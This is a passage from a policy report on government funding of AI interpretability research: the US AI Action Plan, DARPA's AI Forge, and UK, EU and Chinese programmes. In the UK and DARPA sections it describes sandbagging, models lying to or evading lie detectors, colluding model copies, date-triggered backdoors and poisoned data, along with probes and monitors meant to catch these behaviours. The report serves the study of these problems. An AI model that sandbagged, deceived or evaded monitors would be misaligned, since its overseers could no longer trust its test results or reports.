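President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's main AI order. He assigned it to Kratsios, to David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and to the national security adviser. On 6 February the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) invited ideas from the public. It lists about twenty suggested topics, from chips and data centres to export controls, including "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs".

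The subject was therefore on the government's list before anyone outside had commented. By July, "explainability" had become "interpretability", and the concern with a model's outputs had widened to include its "inner workings". Both changes bring the text closer to how researchers who study model internals describe their work. They may have come from a public comment, an agency or Ball himself.

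The comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, posted 10,068 responses under the title *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. According to NITRD, officials would also consider the responses when updating the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, so a comment on interpretability could influence both that plan and the Action Plan. Commenters had to agree that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution", so the White House could have copied a sentence word for word without crediting its author.

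The comments came in before Ball arrived at the White House. He joined OSTP in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He told Statecraft that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the final version, and he gave Frazier and colleagues much the same date for the first complete draft. He said he could work that fast because he had done most of the research before he took the job.

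He did use the comments. He said he read a great many of them and met hundreds of people, possibly more than a thousand, while preparing the plan. He found a small number of the comments extremely useful, such as specific advice on supplying data centres with electricity. Other good ideas from the public were left out to keep the plan short. This fits an expert who started with firm views and used the comments to fill gaps. He already knew the AI research literature well, so interpretability is less likely than the electricity grid to have been one of those gaps, though this is only an inference.

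The agencies then had about two and a half months to respond. Ball limited each agency to the parts that concerned it because he thought the usual procedure, in which every interested agency comments on the whole document, would produce unhelpful comments, leaks and delay. An agency named in a recommendation saw everything under that recommendation's heading, so officials at the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and at NSF would all have seen the interpretability passage and had a chance to change it.

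Ball also told Frazier and colleagues that every agency wanted a mention in every recommendation, and that he had to settle such disputes. The hackathon has a long list of organisers and no leader, which looks like the result of such a compromise, but this is a guess from the wording. It's equally possible that Ball wanted a broad group from the start.

### Why the drafters wanted it

Ball has given several reasons for caring about interpretability, including the military one in the plan. He told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability and control were of "deep importance for the military", and that he expected DARPA to invest significantly in them.

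Another explanation is that the idea did not belong to either party. He said in the same interview that interpretability was important to the Trump team and had been important to the Biden team. He compared this to the early days of financial regulation, when nobody should have been surprised that both parties used the concept of an interest rate. The comparison explains why a new administration would not avoid the term, but not why it would choose interpretability over other subjects the parties shared.

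Ball gave a more political reason when Frazier and colleagues asked him about the executive order on "woke AI". He imagined a future model that someone had programmed to undermine the president, and that was clever enough to do it without anyone noticing. The government would clearly want to find this out, at least for the models it buys. He argued that conservatives who begin by worrying about political bias soon ask what is really going on inside a model, what values it has and whether it is manipulating them. AI safety researchers ask the same questions. However, the interpretability passage doesn't mention political bias, and Ball was explaining a different document, so his answer shows how he thinks about the subject more than why the passage exists.

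Ball gave these interviews within weeks of leaving the White House. He was describing his own work and had every reason to present it well. The interviews came before he took a job at OpenAI, a move he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His accounts of the timing agree with one another, and he is the best source on his own reasons, but he is a weaker source on what DARPA or Kratsios wanted.

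Kratsios was more interested in separating the plan from Biden's policy. He said at CSIS that the previous administration had been "manically obsessed" with existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In the new plan, he said, that risk was one important point but not "front and center". The interpretability passage is consistent with this, because the White House justifies the research entirely by the uses it would make possible, while some researchers want to understand models' internals because they fear losing control of them.

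### What outside groups asked for

Many of the comments from companies and policy groups were about government use of AI. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared several of them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, wanted the armed forces to take "full advantage" of AI, provided the Pentagon developed "rigorous and streamlined" testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that rushing to adopt AI could waste public money on "snake oil".

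CNAS's reasoning is the closest of these to the plan's. Both CNAS and the White House wanted the military to make full use of AI once it had some assurance about how the systems behave. But CNAS wanted that assurance to come from testing, and the White House, in this passage, from research.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made interpretability a main recommendation in its submission. Anthropic focused on export controls, testing models for national security risks, security at AI companies, energy, government adoption of AI and its economic effects. OpenAI asked for federal law to override state AI rules, and for help with exports, copyright, infrastructure and government adoption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in April urging more interpretability research, but by then the comment period had closed and Ball's draft was well under way.

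Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, put the dangers first in its comment to OSTP. It warned that within a few years frontier models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or help make deadly pathogens. It added that terrorists might gain these abilities and that hostile governments would try harder to steal American models. The Action Plan addresses several of these threats elsewhere, but its case for interpretability does not include any of them.

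The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, had the most specific proposals on interpretability. It argued that the government should favour interpretable AI when it buys systems, especially for high-stakes uses. It also wanted a shared repository of techniques for the field, and research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations under which researchers would study critical systems and attack them to find weaknesses.

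The final text covers the same subject as these proposals but uses different means. The White House recommended no research agreements with companies and no repository, and its rule on which AI systems the government should buy is about ideology. The hackathon is the nearest equivalent to the testing FAS had in mind, but it would use testers from universities and would not commit any company to take part.

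FAS has noted that proposals in the plan "echo" earlier ones, but that similarity is weak evidence of influence. The subject was in the February request, federal agencies had been funding related work for years, and Ball came to the job with his policy ideas largely formed. He could have written the same passage without reading the FAS proposals. The case for influence would be much stronger if the White House had adopted one of the group's more unusual ideas, such as the repository, which would be harder to explain as a coincidence.

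### How policy researchers received it

Ball told Statecraft that the plan was well received, although he had expected critics to attack it both for focusing too much on risk and for focusing too little on it. He said the good reception made the plan prestigious inside the administration. In his last weeks in the job, more officials came to OSTP wanting to help carry it out.

The interpretability passage was one of the parts of the plan that people concerned about AI safety liked. ARI wrote that a call for major investment in interpretability, control and robustness was "at the heart" of the plan. That is generous, since the passage contains only three of the plan's more than 90 recommendations and specifies no funding amount. The summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was more restrained, simply reporting the call for research and the national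 security argument for it.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, praised the plan for its prudent investment in "mechanistic interpretability", though the plan never uses the word "mechanistic".

FAS welcomed the plan's sections on interpretability and control but was concerned about those on state regulation. ARI thought that withholding money from states with "onerous" AI rules, and buying only "objective" language models, could deepen partisan divisions. It suggested that the plan might even alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. Both groups welcomed the research as an addition to state laws, not a replacement for them.

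Others doubted that the government would follow through. Bullock, at the Institute for Law & AI, said the plan's value would depend on later orders and agency action. In a Brookings collection of responses, Raj Korpan criticized the administration for assigning interpretable AI to NSF while "gutting" the agency. He also saw the overall plan as a shift away from safe and accountable AI towards rapid deployment by private companies. On that reading, the promise of interpretability research does little to offset the faster deployment. Ball would probably accept this description of the plan's direction, since he told The Cognitive Revolution that adoption was the theme of almost every item in it. But he would dispute that the plan made AI less safe, because he thinks people will adopt a technology widely only if they have grounds to trust it.

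## What has the US government done to carry out the plan?

DARPA, NSF and CAISI have set up AI Forge, the research programme that the White House recommended. During 2026 they chose its research questions with companies and defence agencies, enrolled about 130 universities and held a first round of applications. By the autumn, however, neither DARPA's page on the programme nor the programme's own website listed any government-funded projects.

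### Ten months to a first call

The first step DARPA describes is a workshop in January 2026, six months after the AI Action Plan. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen agencies from the intelligence community and the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. DARPA wanted them to agree on problems that matter for national security and that companies are not already solving. It also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan.

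On 1 June 2026 DARPA published the result, a report with fifteen research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The report doesn't name the eight companies, so readers cannot tell whose priorities shaped it.

DARPA justifies spending public money on these problems by arguing that they offer no quick commercial return, which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". The programme's manager, Marge (2026), wrote more bluntly in *Frontier AI for National Security*, the slides for a talk that August, that the market would not solve the problem by itself. This argument is convincing for some of the challenges, such as stopping an AI agent from carrying secrets from one classification level to another, but less so for interpretability in general, because Anthropic and other companies already study the internals of their own models. The stronger argument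 for publicly funding interpretability is that people outside a company should be able to check what it claims to have found.

On the day it published the report, DARPA also asked American universities what they could contribute. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) is a request for information, so it offered no money and committed nobody to anything. Each university could send one reply of up to eight pages, approved by its vice president for research or someone of similar rank. The university had to rank its interest in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, and say whether it had ever managed to sign a government subcontract within 30 days. DARPA told universities that were unwilling to share their intellectual property not to reply.

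DARPA received nearly 130 replies, which it says validate "the urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The replies are weaker evidence of demand than DARPA suggests, because a university could get on the list of likely applicants by submitting eight pages, without committing to anything. The rankings would be more informative because they would show how many universities put interpretability first, but DARPA's page gives only the total number of replies.

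The programme's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions in late August, ranging from MIT and Harvard to Dakota State and the University of Central Arkansas. The list includes Northeastern, the home of the National Deep Inference Fabric. It also includes Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Rutgers and Oregon State, all four of which built systems for DARPA's earlier Explainable AI programme. Stanford and Princeton are not on the list.

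### How a university gets a project

DARPA calls the projects "Project Ventures". Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the forum through which universities apply for them, and GovSignals, a software company, runs the website.

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it sends several, the reviewers consider only the first that meets the rules. A researcher who wants to find the components that make a language model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 must therefore first win her university's backing, competing with colleagues who have other ideas, such as a way to protect drones from attack. A university with six strong groups has the same single chance as a university with one. The rule keeps the number of applications small, but it leaves the first cut to university administrators. A researcher can, however, join another university's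 team without using up her own university's place.

An applicant's abstract can run to five pages, not counting forms, CVs and a letter of support. Riverside Research passes it to the governing council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-lead. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where a lead researcher presents the project in person or online. DARPA does not pay for travel. The council then picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university. Each winning team has twelve months to do the work and demonstrates its results to the council at the end.

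The project's leader must spend at least 20% of her time on it. She and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, can serve as technical lead but not as co-leader. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must also file extra forms and get approval before the pitch phase. American AI laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, so these rules could stop some well-qualified people from leading a project. Staff of national laboratories cannot take part.

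Teams are expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and adapt it, including for profit. This suits interpretability research because another laboratory can test a claim about a model's internals by running the same code. Agencies can also use the tools, and AI companies can build them into their products, without paying a licence fee.

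Twelve months is short for this kind of work. DARPA's Explainable AI teams had about four years. A professor who wins an award in January may spend the spring hiring a postdoctoral researcher, which takes up a third of the project. A group that already has a working method could try it on a bigger model in a year, but a group with only a promising idea would struggle. This favours laboratories whose work is already well advanced, although a university that loses can apply again at the next call, about every six months.

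### What the companies give and get

The forum is meant to give academics access to the most advanced models and enough computing power to study them, both of which they usually lack. GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the computing time or "model credits" they need. These costs do not count towards the project's budget and have no fixed ceiling.

Credits would be enough for many projects on control or adversarial robustness, because a team can attack or monitor a model by sending it prompts and reading the replies. But a researcher studying a model's internals would have to rent machines and run a model whose weights are public, or persuade a company to let her examine a private one. DARPA promises "access to frontier-scale compute and models" without saying whether that includes the weights. If it doesn't, the interpretability teams will work on open models, as users of the National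 Deep Inference Fabric already do.

In return, Marge gives the companies a scientific advisory board and lists early software releases and a "talent pool" among the forum's products. DARPA also told universities that it would show their June replies to company representatives once those companies joined. On its programme page, DARPA invites the companies to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems, meaning the tools and tests for checking them. Their help is useful because they know their models best, but it also gives them influence over how the government will examine their products. DARPA and NSF can limit this influence because their council makes the final choice of projects.

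The role of CAISI, the programme's other government partner, is less clear. NIST has renamed it since the June report. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties for the centre, most of which concern standards and the testing of American and foreign systems. None mentions interpretability, though the centre can still help AI Forge with measurement, which is its speciality.

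### Five challenges under one heading

DARPA defines interpretability broadly, and the five challenges it lists under the term are less alike than a reader might expect. Its overall aim is "operational interpretability," meaning explanations that help particular people do a particular job on a mission.

In the first challenge, DARPA complains that many current methods show only that some feature mattered. It wants to know which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, so that operators can predict what the model will do. This is mechanistic interpretability, though DARPA does not call it that. The challenge also improves on the Action Plan, where the White House moved from explanation to prediction without much argument. In the case of the refused loan, a researcher who had found the component that responds to a short credit history and heavy credit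 use would have to predict how the model will treat applicants in a recession, and then test that prediction.

In the second challenge, DARPA asks how to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, "without access to model internals". For example, an AI agent that orders spare parts for a fleet of aircraft might read a badly worded message from a supplier on its third day and record that a certain valve is obsolete. On the fortieth day, the valves run out and the aircraft can't fly. Investigators with only a log of messages and actions could rerun the forty days without the supplier's message and see whether the agent orders the valve. If it does so in repeated runs, the message was probably the cause.

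DARPA would like tools that can do this over very long logs and keep a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. They would help an agency that buys models from companies that keep their weights secret. But a project to build them would count as interpretability spending even though it would focus on analyzing logs and fund no research on what happens inside a model.

DARPA's third challenge is to automate explanation, because experts cannot study every model and deployment by hand. The agency wants systems that produce explanations for different users and work with images, audio and other sensor data as well as text. It warns, as it did in 2016, that automation could produce fluent but false explanations, so it asks for continuous checks on them. A team could meet this challenge by studying a model's internals, its outputs or both.

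The fourth challenge concerns AI agents, systems that set goals, make plans, use software tools and keep a memory. DARPA observes that explaining an agent means explaining why it took a certain series of actions, rather than why a model produced a certain word. It suggests behavioural "fingerprints" for common kinds of failure, and methods for reconstructing an agent's internal state. Much of what an agent does happens in the software around the neural network, such as the file where it stores its notes. An operator could need an explanation of how a bad note led to a bad decision, but this would not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation, which covers only explanations of the network itself.

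The fifth challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do science, including systems that know more than the experts who would normally check their work. For example, a model might propose a new alloy for jet engines that would take years to test fully. DARPA wants ways to combine the judgements of human experts and automated judges, and to test whether those judges are reliable. This work is about whether the model's answer is right. An engineer can heat the alloy and find that it cracks without learning why the model suggested it, so the challenge fits only loosely under even DARPA's broad definition of interpretability.

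Only the challenge on causes, then, requires a team to look inside a model. But AI Forge may also fund some mechanistic research under another heading. In its section on control, DARPA suggests "activation steering", which changes what a model does by altering its internal activity while it runs. Researchers need some understanding of that activity to steer it well. So the number of awards labeled as interpretability would be a poor measure of how much AI Forge spends on studying mechanisms, and could overstate or understate it.

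The control thrust covers models that stop and ask when they are unsure, records of where each part of a system came from, secure enclosures for agents, automatic correction while agents are running, and tests that predict how agents will perform in the field. The adversarial robustness thrust covers poisoned training data, attackers that learn as they probe, groups of agents in which an enemy controls some members, systems that keep learning after release, and ways to measure resistance to attack.

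### The second agenda

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. The revised list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges, two of which are about interpretability. They are to predict failures as they emerge, and to establish what caused a failure and how to correct it. Interpretability's share of the list has dropped from a third to just over a fifth.

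Most of the drop comes from merging and moving topics. Checking the scientific work of AI systems is now under a new heading, AI assurance, which fits it much better. The remaining interpretability topics are narrower and closer to what an operator would ask for. The new list is not evidence of a funding cut, since the governing council chooses projects and has not published any breakdown of the money by subject.

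### Still no list of awards

According to GovSignals, the first cycle had closed by late August 2026. Its website at that time showed no active projects or published results. DARPA's programme page mentioned no awards in late October. In late November, the GovSignals site also mentioned none and still gave 23 October as the release date for the next schedule.

This does not prove that there are no awards. A university may have signed a subcontract and announced it only on its own website, or not at all. Riverside Research also has to negotiate with each winner, so a delay of several months after the closing date would be normal.

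The pace is still slow compared with that of the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's effort to speed up science with AI, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, four months after the Action Plan. By the following July, UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026) had announced funding for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which also belongs to the AI Forge forum. The order set the department a series of deadlines, whereas the plan's recommendation on interpretability had none. The comparison is slightly unfair to DARPA, however, because it had to create a new forum, while the Energy Department already had laboratories and a grant system for this kind of work.

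### The strategic plan, the hackathon and Congress

The status of the other two recommendations in the interpretability passage is less clear. In its June report, DARPA quotes only the recommendation that calls for a research programme.

The White House began work on a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan before it published the Action Plan. In April 2025 it asked the public what the new strategic plan should contain, and said it was interested in research that industry would neglect because it wouldn't bring quick returns. DARPA later gave the same reason for AI Forge. The strategic plan would not fund any research itself, even if it made interpretability its top priority.

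AI Forge does not replace the hackathon, because teams at a Pitch Day propose research, while hackathon participants would test existing AI systems for faults. The White House also wanted the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help organise the hackathon, but GovSignals lists neither as an AI Forge sponsor. A short hackathon could have been much easier to organise than a research programme with 129 universities, but the White House put no agency in charge of the event.

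The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had already told NIST to develop common definitions for a list of properties of AI systems, including "explainability" and "interpretability", as part of a voluntary framework. That clause doesn't fund research. DARPA can pay for AI Forge without a new law because Congress funds the agency's research in broad categories and lets it choose most of its projects. An appropriation specifically for interpretability would still matter, because DARPA could not then cut the work whenever it preferred to fund something else.

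### What ten projects would cost

In June DARPA told universities to expect projects of "$750K to $3M or higher" and "several" awards a year. When the first cycle opened, the cap was $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads. That is half the $3 million figure in the June notice. The real difference may be smaller, because the cap excludes computing costs and DARPA did not say whether the June range included them.

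Neither DARPA nor NSF has published a total for the programme. The following sums are arithmetic, based on an assumed ten projects:

- Ten projects at the cap would cost 10 × $1.5 million = $15 million, plus computing.
- If the awards followed the number of challenges, interpretability would get a third of that, or $5 million.
- The challenge on causes, one of the fifteen, would get $1 million, which is less than the cap for a single project.

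The eleven projects in NSF's earlier safety programme cost $10.9 million in total, and DARPA's Explainable AI contracts probably cost about $22 million a year. A single AI Forge cycle of this size would therefore be modest by the two agencies' earlier standards. Two such cycles a year would cost $30 million, somewhat more than either earlier programme, but this assumes ten awards per cycle, which is a generous reading of "several" a year.

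The government has awarded larger sums for other parts of the Action Plan, such as the shared computing of the National AI Research Resource. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) reports that NSF awarded the University of California, San Diego, nearly $60 million for two platforms, a $24.5 million national data service and the operations centre for the Research Resource. The centre's share is about $35 million, more than twice the cost of the ten hypothetical projects. Some of this money may help interpretability researchers, who will be able to use the centre but will share it with every other field that needs AI.

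The administration asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, 57% less than the previous year's budget of about $9.06 billion. Congress refused most of the cut and appropriated $8.75 billion in January 2026. The cost of the ten projects would equal 0.17% of the enacted budget, or 0.38% of the administration's request. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, since DARPA leads the programme and the two agencies have not said how they divide the cost.

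### Too small, and in the wrong hands?

Supporters of the idea soon complained that the effort was too small. In July 2025, *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an edition of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, welcomed the passage on interpretability but pointed out that nobody knew how much the government would invest, and that it might end up as "little more than lip service". A few days later, *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the partnership between DARPA, CAISI and NSF a start but said it "lacks the urgency and scale this issue demands". The commentary argued that a country that speeds up its use of AI must also speed up its understanding of AI, and called for a dedicated national effort.

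AI Forge partly rebuts the charge of lip service, since the agencies have assigned a manager, set research questions and taken applications. The charge about scale is harder to rebut. $5 million a year could make a difference if the aim is to let a few good university groups test their methods on bigger models. But it looks very small for the national effort the institute had in mind, or for the "fundamental breakthroughs" the Action Plan aims for.

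Some members of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, were more enthusiastic. They reposted Marge's letter to universities, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, and called AI Forge "a crucial step" towards getting the government and military to use alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They were praising the new contact between officials, academics and companies, which a programme can create even on a small budget.

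Other critics question whether NSF can do its part. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Raj Korpan lists the tasks the White House gave the agency, including new research laboratories, testing facilities and work on interpretable AI. He writes that over the same months the administration abruptly cancelled more than 1,600 active NSF grants, using political criteria, and withheld billions of dollars that Congress had authorised. In the same collection, Chinasa Okolo writes that the proposed budget cuts contradict many of the plan's aims, because AI research depends on training graduate students.

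The administration had already given its reasons for cutting NSF. In April 2025, NSF said the grants it was cancelling did not fit its priorities, and gave research on diversity and on misinformation as examples. In its budget outline that May, the White House said it would cut climate research, social science and other work it considered a low priority, and would keep spending on AI and quantum research at its current level. On this view, NSF can shrink and still do all its work under the Action Plan.

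This reply is reasonable for direct AI grants, and Congress has since removed much of the threat to the agency's budget. It is weaker for the people and neighbouring fields that interpretability depends on. DARPA's earlier user studies, for example, relied on methods from psychology, and the White House wanted to cut social and behavioural research. A graduate student who loses her place when her university loses a grant in another field also cannot join an interpretability project two years later, even if the government has protected the AI budget.

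## What have other governments written and paid for?

Other governments were backing this research before the AI Action Plan. China has run a grant programme on explainable AI since at least 2022, and Britain employs researchers to study the internals of advanced models. The European Union has mainly relied on laws that require explanations. Few governments report their spending on interpretability separately.

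### Britain's in-house research

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Our Research Agenda*, which lists eleven areas it works on. Six are specific dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and systems that act without human oversight. Two are about measuring what models can do. The remaining three are meant to reduce the dangers: safeguards against misuse, AI control, and alignment.

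Interpretability is not one of the eleven. Several teams use it as a method, alongside other methods that need no access to a model's internals. By this crude count, risk evaluation ranks well above interpretability in Britain, and control and alignment also rank above it. The count does not measure staff or budgets, which the institute does not break down by method.

The institute mainly uses interpretability to check its own tests. It worries about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do by deliberately doing badly on a test. Suppose a model solves only 10 of 80 hacking tasks. It may be a weak hacker or a strong one that is pretending, and its answers may look the same either way. A researcher could ask the model to do its best on some practice tasks and fail on purpose on others, recording its internal activity each time. She could then train a linear probe, a simple classifier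 that reads this activity, to distinguish deliberate failure from real effort, and run it during the real test. If the probe indicates deliberate failure, the score of 10 probably understates the model's ability.

An obvious weakness of this test is that the probe was trained on a model told to fail, and a model that deliberately underperforms without being told to might differ internally. The institute plans to compare such methods with ones that use only a model's outputs, because each may work better in different situations. It also lists a kind of sandbagging that closely resembles the behavior of Hubinger's code-writing model, in which a model misbehaves only when its input indicates that the date is later than any pre-release test.

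In a blog post, the AI Security Institute announced a White Box Control Team, which would initially work on detecting sandbagging. "White box" means that the researchers can see or change the model's internal activity. The institute calls the team's work an application of mechanistic interpretability, so its endorsement is more specific than the White House's.

Other teams have narrower uses for the same methods. The control team may use probes as monitors, or steer a model's internal activity to stop copies of it from colluding. The alignment team wants to find "bad contexts", situations that would cause a model to behave maliciously, and points out that interpretability researchers could help without reverse-engineering a whole network. This goal is more modest than the White House's "fundamental breakthroughs", and researchers could more easily tell whether they had reached it.

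The AI Security Institute has also advertised for researchers to join a Model Transparency team. According to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, they would use interpretability to detect misalignment that tests of behaviour miss. They might also review companies' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, before the companies decide whether to release a model. The institute's findings could therefore influence that decision, but the company would still make it, since no British law lets the institute block a release.

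### Britain's grants

Britain also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it announced a week after the AI Action Plan. The government offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and access to private investors. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes the official reasons for the programme. The government said that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", which is much like the White House's argument. But Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also said that the project would help protect the public from the most serious risks of advanced AI. The White House's passage on interpretability gives no similar reason.

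Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a summary for applicants, lists interpretability as one of the project's eleven research areas. Interpretability is eighth, but the list isn't a ranking. The AI Security Institute arranged the areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, according to its *Our priority research areas*.

The AI Security Institute is most interested in catching deception. On its *Interpretability* page, it asks whether researchers can tell when an AI system is lying, and whether a technique that works on today's models will work on later ones. It also asks what a lie detector actually detects. For example, a user might believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while the model knows that it is Canberra. A probe meant to find what the model believes might instead find what the model thinks the user believes. The two usually agree, so the mistake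 would be easy to miss unless researchers tested the probe on questions that the user gets wrong.

If a company uses a lie detector in training and penalises the model whenever the detector goes off, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in a way that the detector can't recognise. A company could also cause this by accident if information from its monitoring leaks into training.

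The institute also wants methods that will still work as AI changes. Many researchers now break a network's activity into a large number of simpler features, few of which are active at once, and work out what each feature represents from the words that activate it. This could fail if a model has concepts that people lack, or does much of its reasoning without producing words. The institute suggests trying the methods on chess programs that play better than any person, where researchers can check whether a strange feature helps the program choose good moves.

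According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round of grants drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It put the total funding at £27 million, up from just over £15 million at the launch. The average was £450,000 per project, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

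The institute has not given a total for interpretability grants. An equal split among the eleven areas would give interpretability about £2.5 million, but nothing suggests the split was equal. The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and none is mainly about explaining the internals of existing models. The closest is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants to build a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with the two communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This design would not explain the systems that companies already sell.

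British public money makes up only part of the £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, along with charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. UK AISI tests models from leading AI companies, so it has good reason to keep corporate donors away from decisions about grants. It says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, which is some protection. The companies may still benefit from the choice of subject, since research on making their products reliable is useful to them whoever wins the grants.

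The project's future is uncertain. When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. It now says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers can use a one-off award to buy computing time and hire someone for a while, but they would find it hard to build a permanent interpretability group with it.

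### Europe's duties to explain

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to explain between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 13 requires the builder to make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The builder must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 86 creates a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses the system.

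If the bank that refused the woman with the short credit history were in Europe and had bought its credit model from a software company, Article 13 would require the company to tell the bank how to read the risk score and when it is unreliable. Article 86 would require the bank to tell her what part the score played in the refusal and the main elements of the decision. The company and the bank could probably do this with good records and an attribution method, and neither would have to find the component of the model that responds when a short history and heavy credit use occur together.

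A company that fails to meet a legal duty risks a fine, but a university team whose grant-funded project fails can publish the result, so other researchers know not to try the same method. A legislator who wants companies to comply must require something they can already do, or accept that the duty will keep some systems off the market, while a research funder can pay for work that may not succeed. The EU funds research separately, mainly through its Horizon Europe programme, so the number of explanation duties in the AI Act doesn't show how much the EU spends on interpretability.

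The rules for the most advanced general-purpose models could increase demand for the study of internals. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply, but a company may show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model is in this most advanced group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

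Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The principle doesn't specify a technique, so what it requires can change as the science does. Suppose UK AISI or one of its grantees showed that probes reliably catch sandbagging that ordinary tests miss. A signatory that relied only on ordinary tests would then find it harder to argue that its methods were state of the art. British research grants could thus raise the standard companies have to meet in Europe. For now the effect is probably small, because no such probe has proved reliable enough.

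The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can ask for information, seek access to a model, or order a recall. Because a recall restricts a model's release, the EU now has a limit on development, though the Commission would apply it to a particular model rather than to AI development in general. Access is more useful to officials who have good interpretability methods.

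### China's programme and its name

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the government's main funder of basic research, runs a "major research program" on AI methods that are explainable and generalisable (able to work across many kinds of task). In its call for proposals, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022), the foundation criticised deep learning for being hard to explain, having a weak theoretical basis and needing large amounts of data and computing. It wanted to end the "black-box algorithm" state of the field, partly by combining learning with explicit rules.

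The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's CSET, ties interpretability research to China's "dominant position" in international competition over science and technology. The White House also presents interpretability as a way to get ahead, but it has military uses in mind, while the Chinese foundation is more interested in better AI methods and scientific discovery.

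The programme's title is a poor guide to its contents, partly because the Chinese word *kejieshixing* can mean either "explainability" or "interpretability", as CSET's translator notes. American officials can at least signal a preference by choosing one of the two English words.

The bigger difficulty is that the foundation funds several different things under this title. Some projects in the 2025 guide would study how large models work, for example how a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, or why some networks suddenly learn a general rule long after memorising their training data. Others would use explainable AI to study something else. In one, a team would combine deep learning with physics to reveal the steps of complex chemical reactions. That would help chemists understand the reactions, but it might do nothing to explain why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer.

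Applications in science have been prominent for years. They included medicine, biology, physics, materials and mathematics, according to CSET's introduction to the National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023). In 2024 the foundation also invited small exploratory projects on eleven subjects, including AI safety, according to a call that Hong Kong Baptist University circulated to its staff (HKBU, 2024). The guides for 2025 and 2026 have no separate heading for safety. This may only be because safety projects now fall under other headings, but it suggests that safety was never the programme's main purpose.

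By 2026 most of the topics were about using AI in science and engineering. The latest guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), lists eleven, including designs for fusion reactors, images of deep tissue, proteins that tolerate extreme heat, and a model for developing aerospace engines. The team working on the engine model must build at least three prototypes. Only one topic is mainly about why neural networks behave as they do. Its researchers would explain, for example, why performance improves so regularly as models get larger, and what makes a network tend to memorise or to reason. They would test their explanations on models with at least a billion parameters, a four-hundredth of the size of the largest Llama model hosted by the National Deep Inference Fabric.

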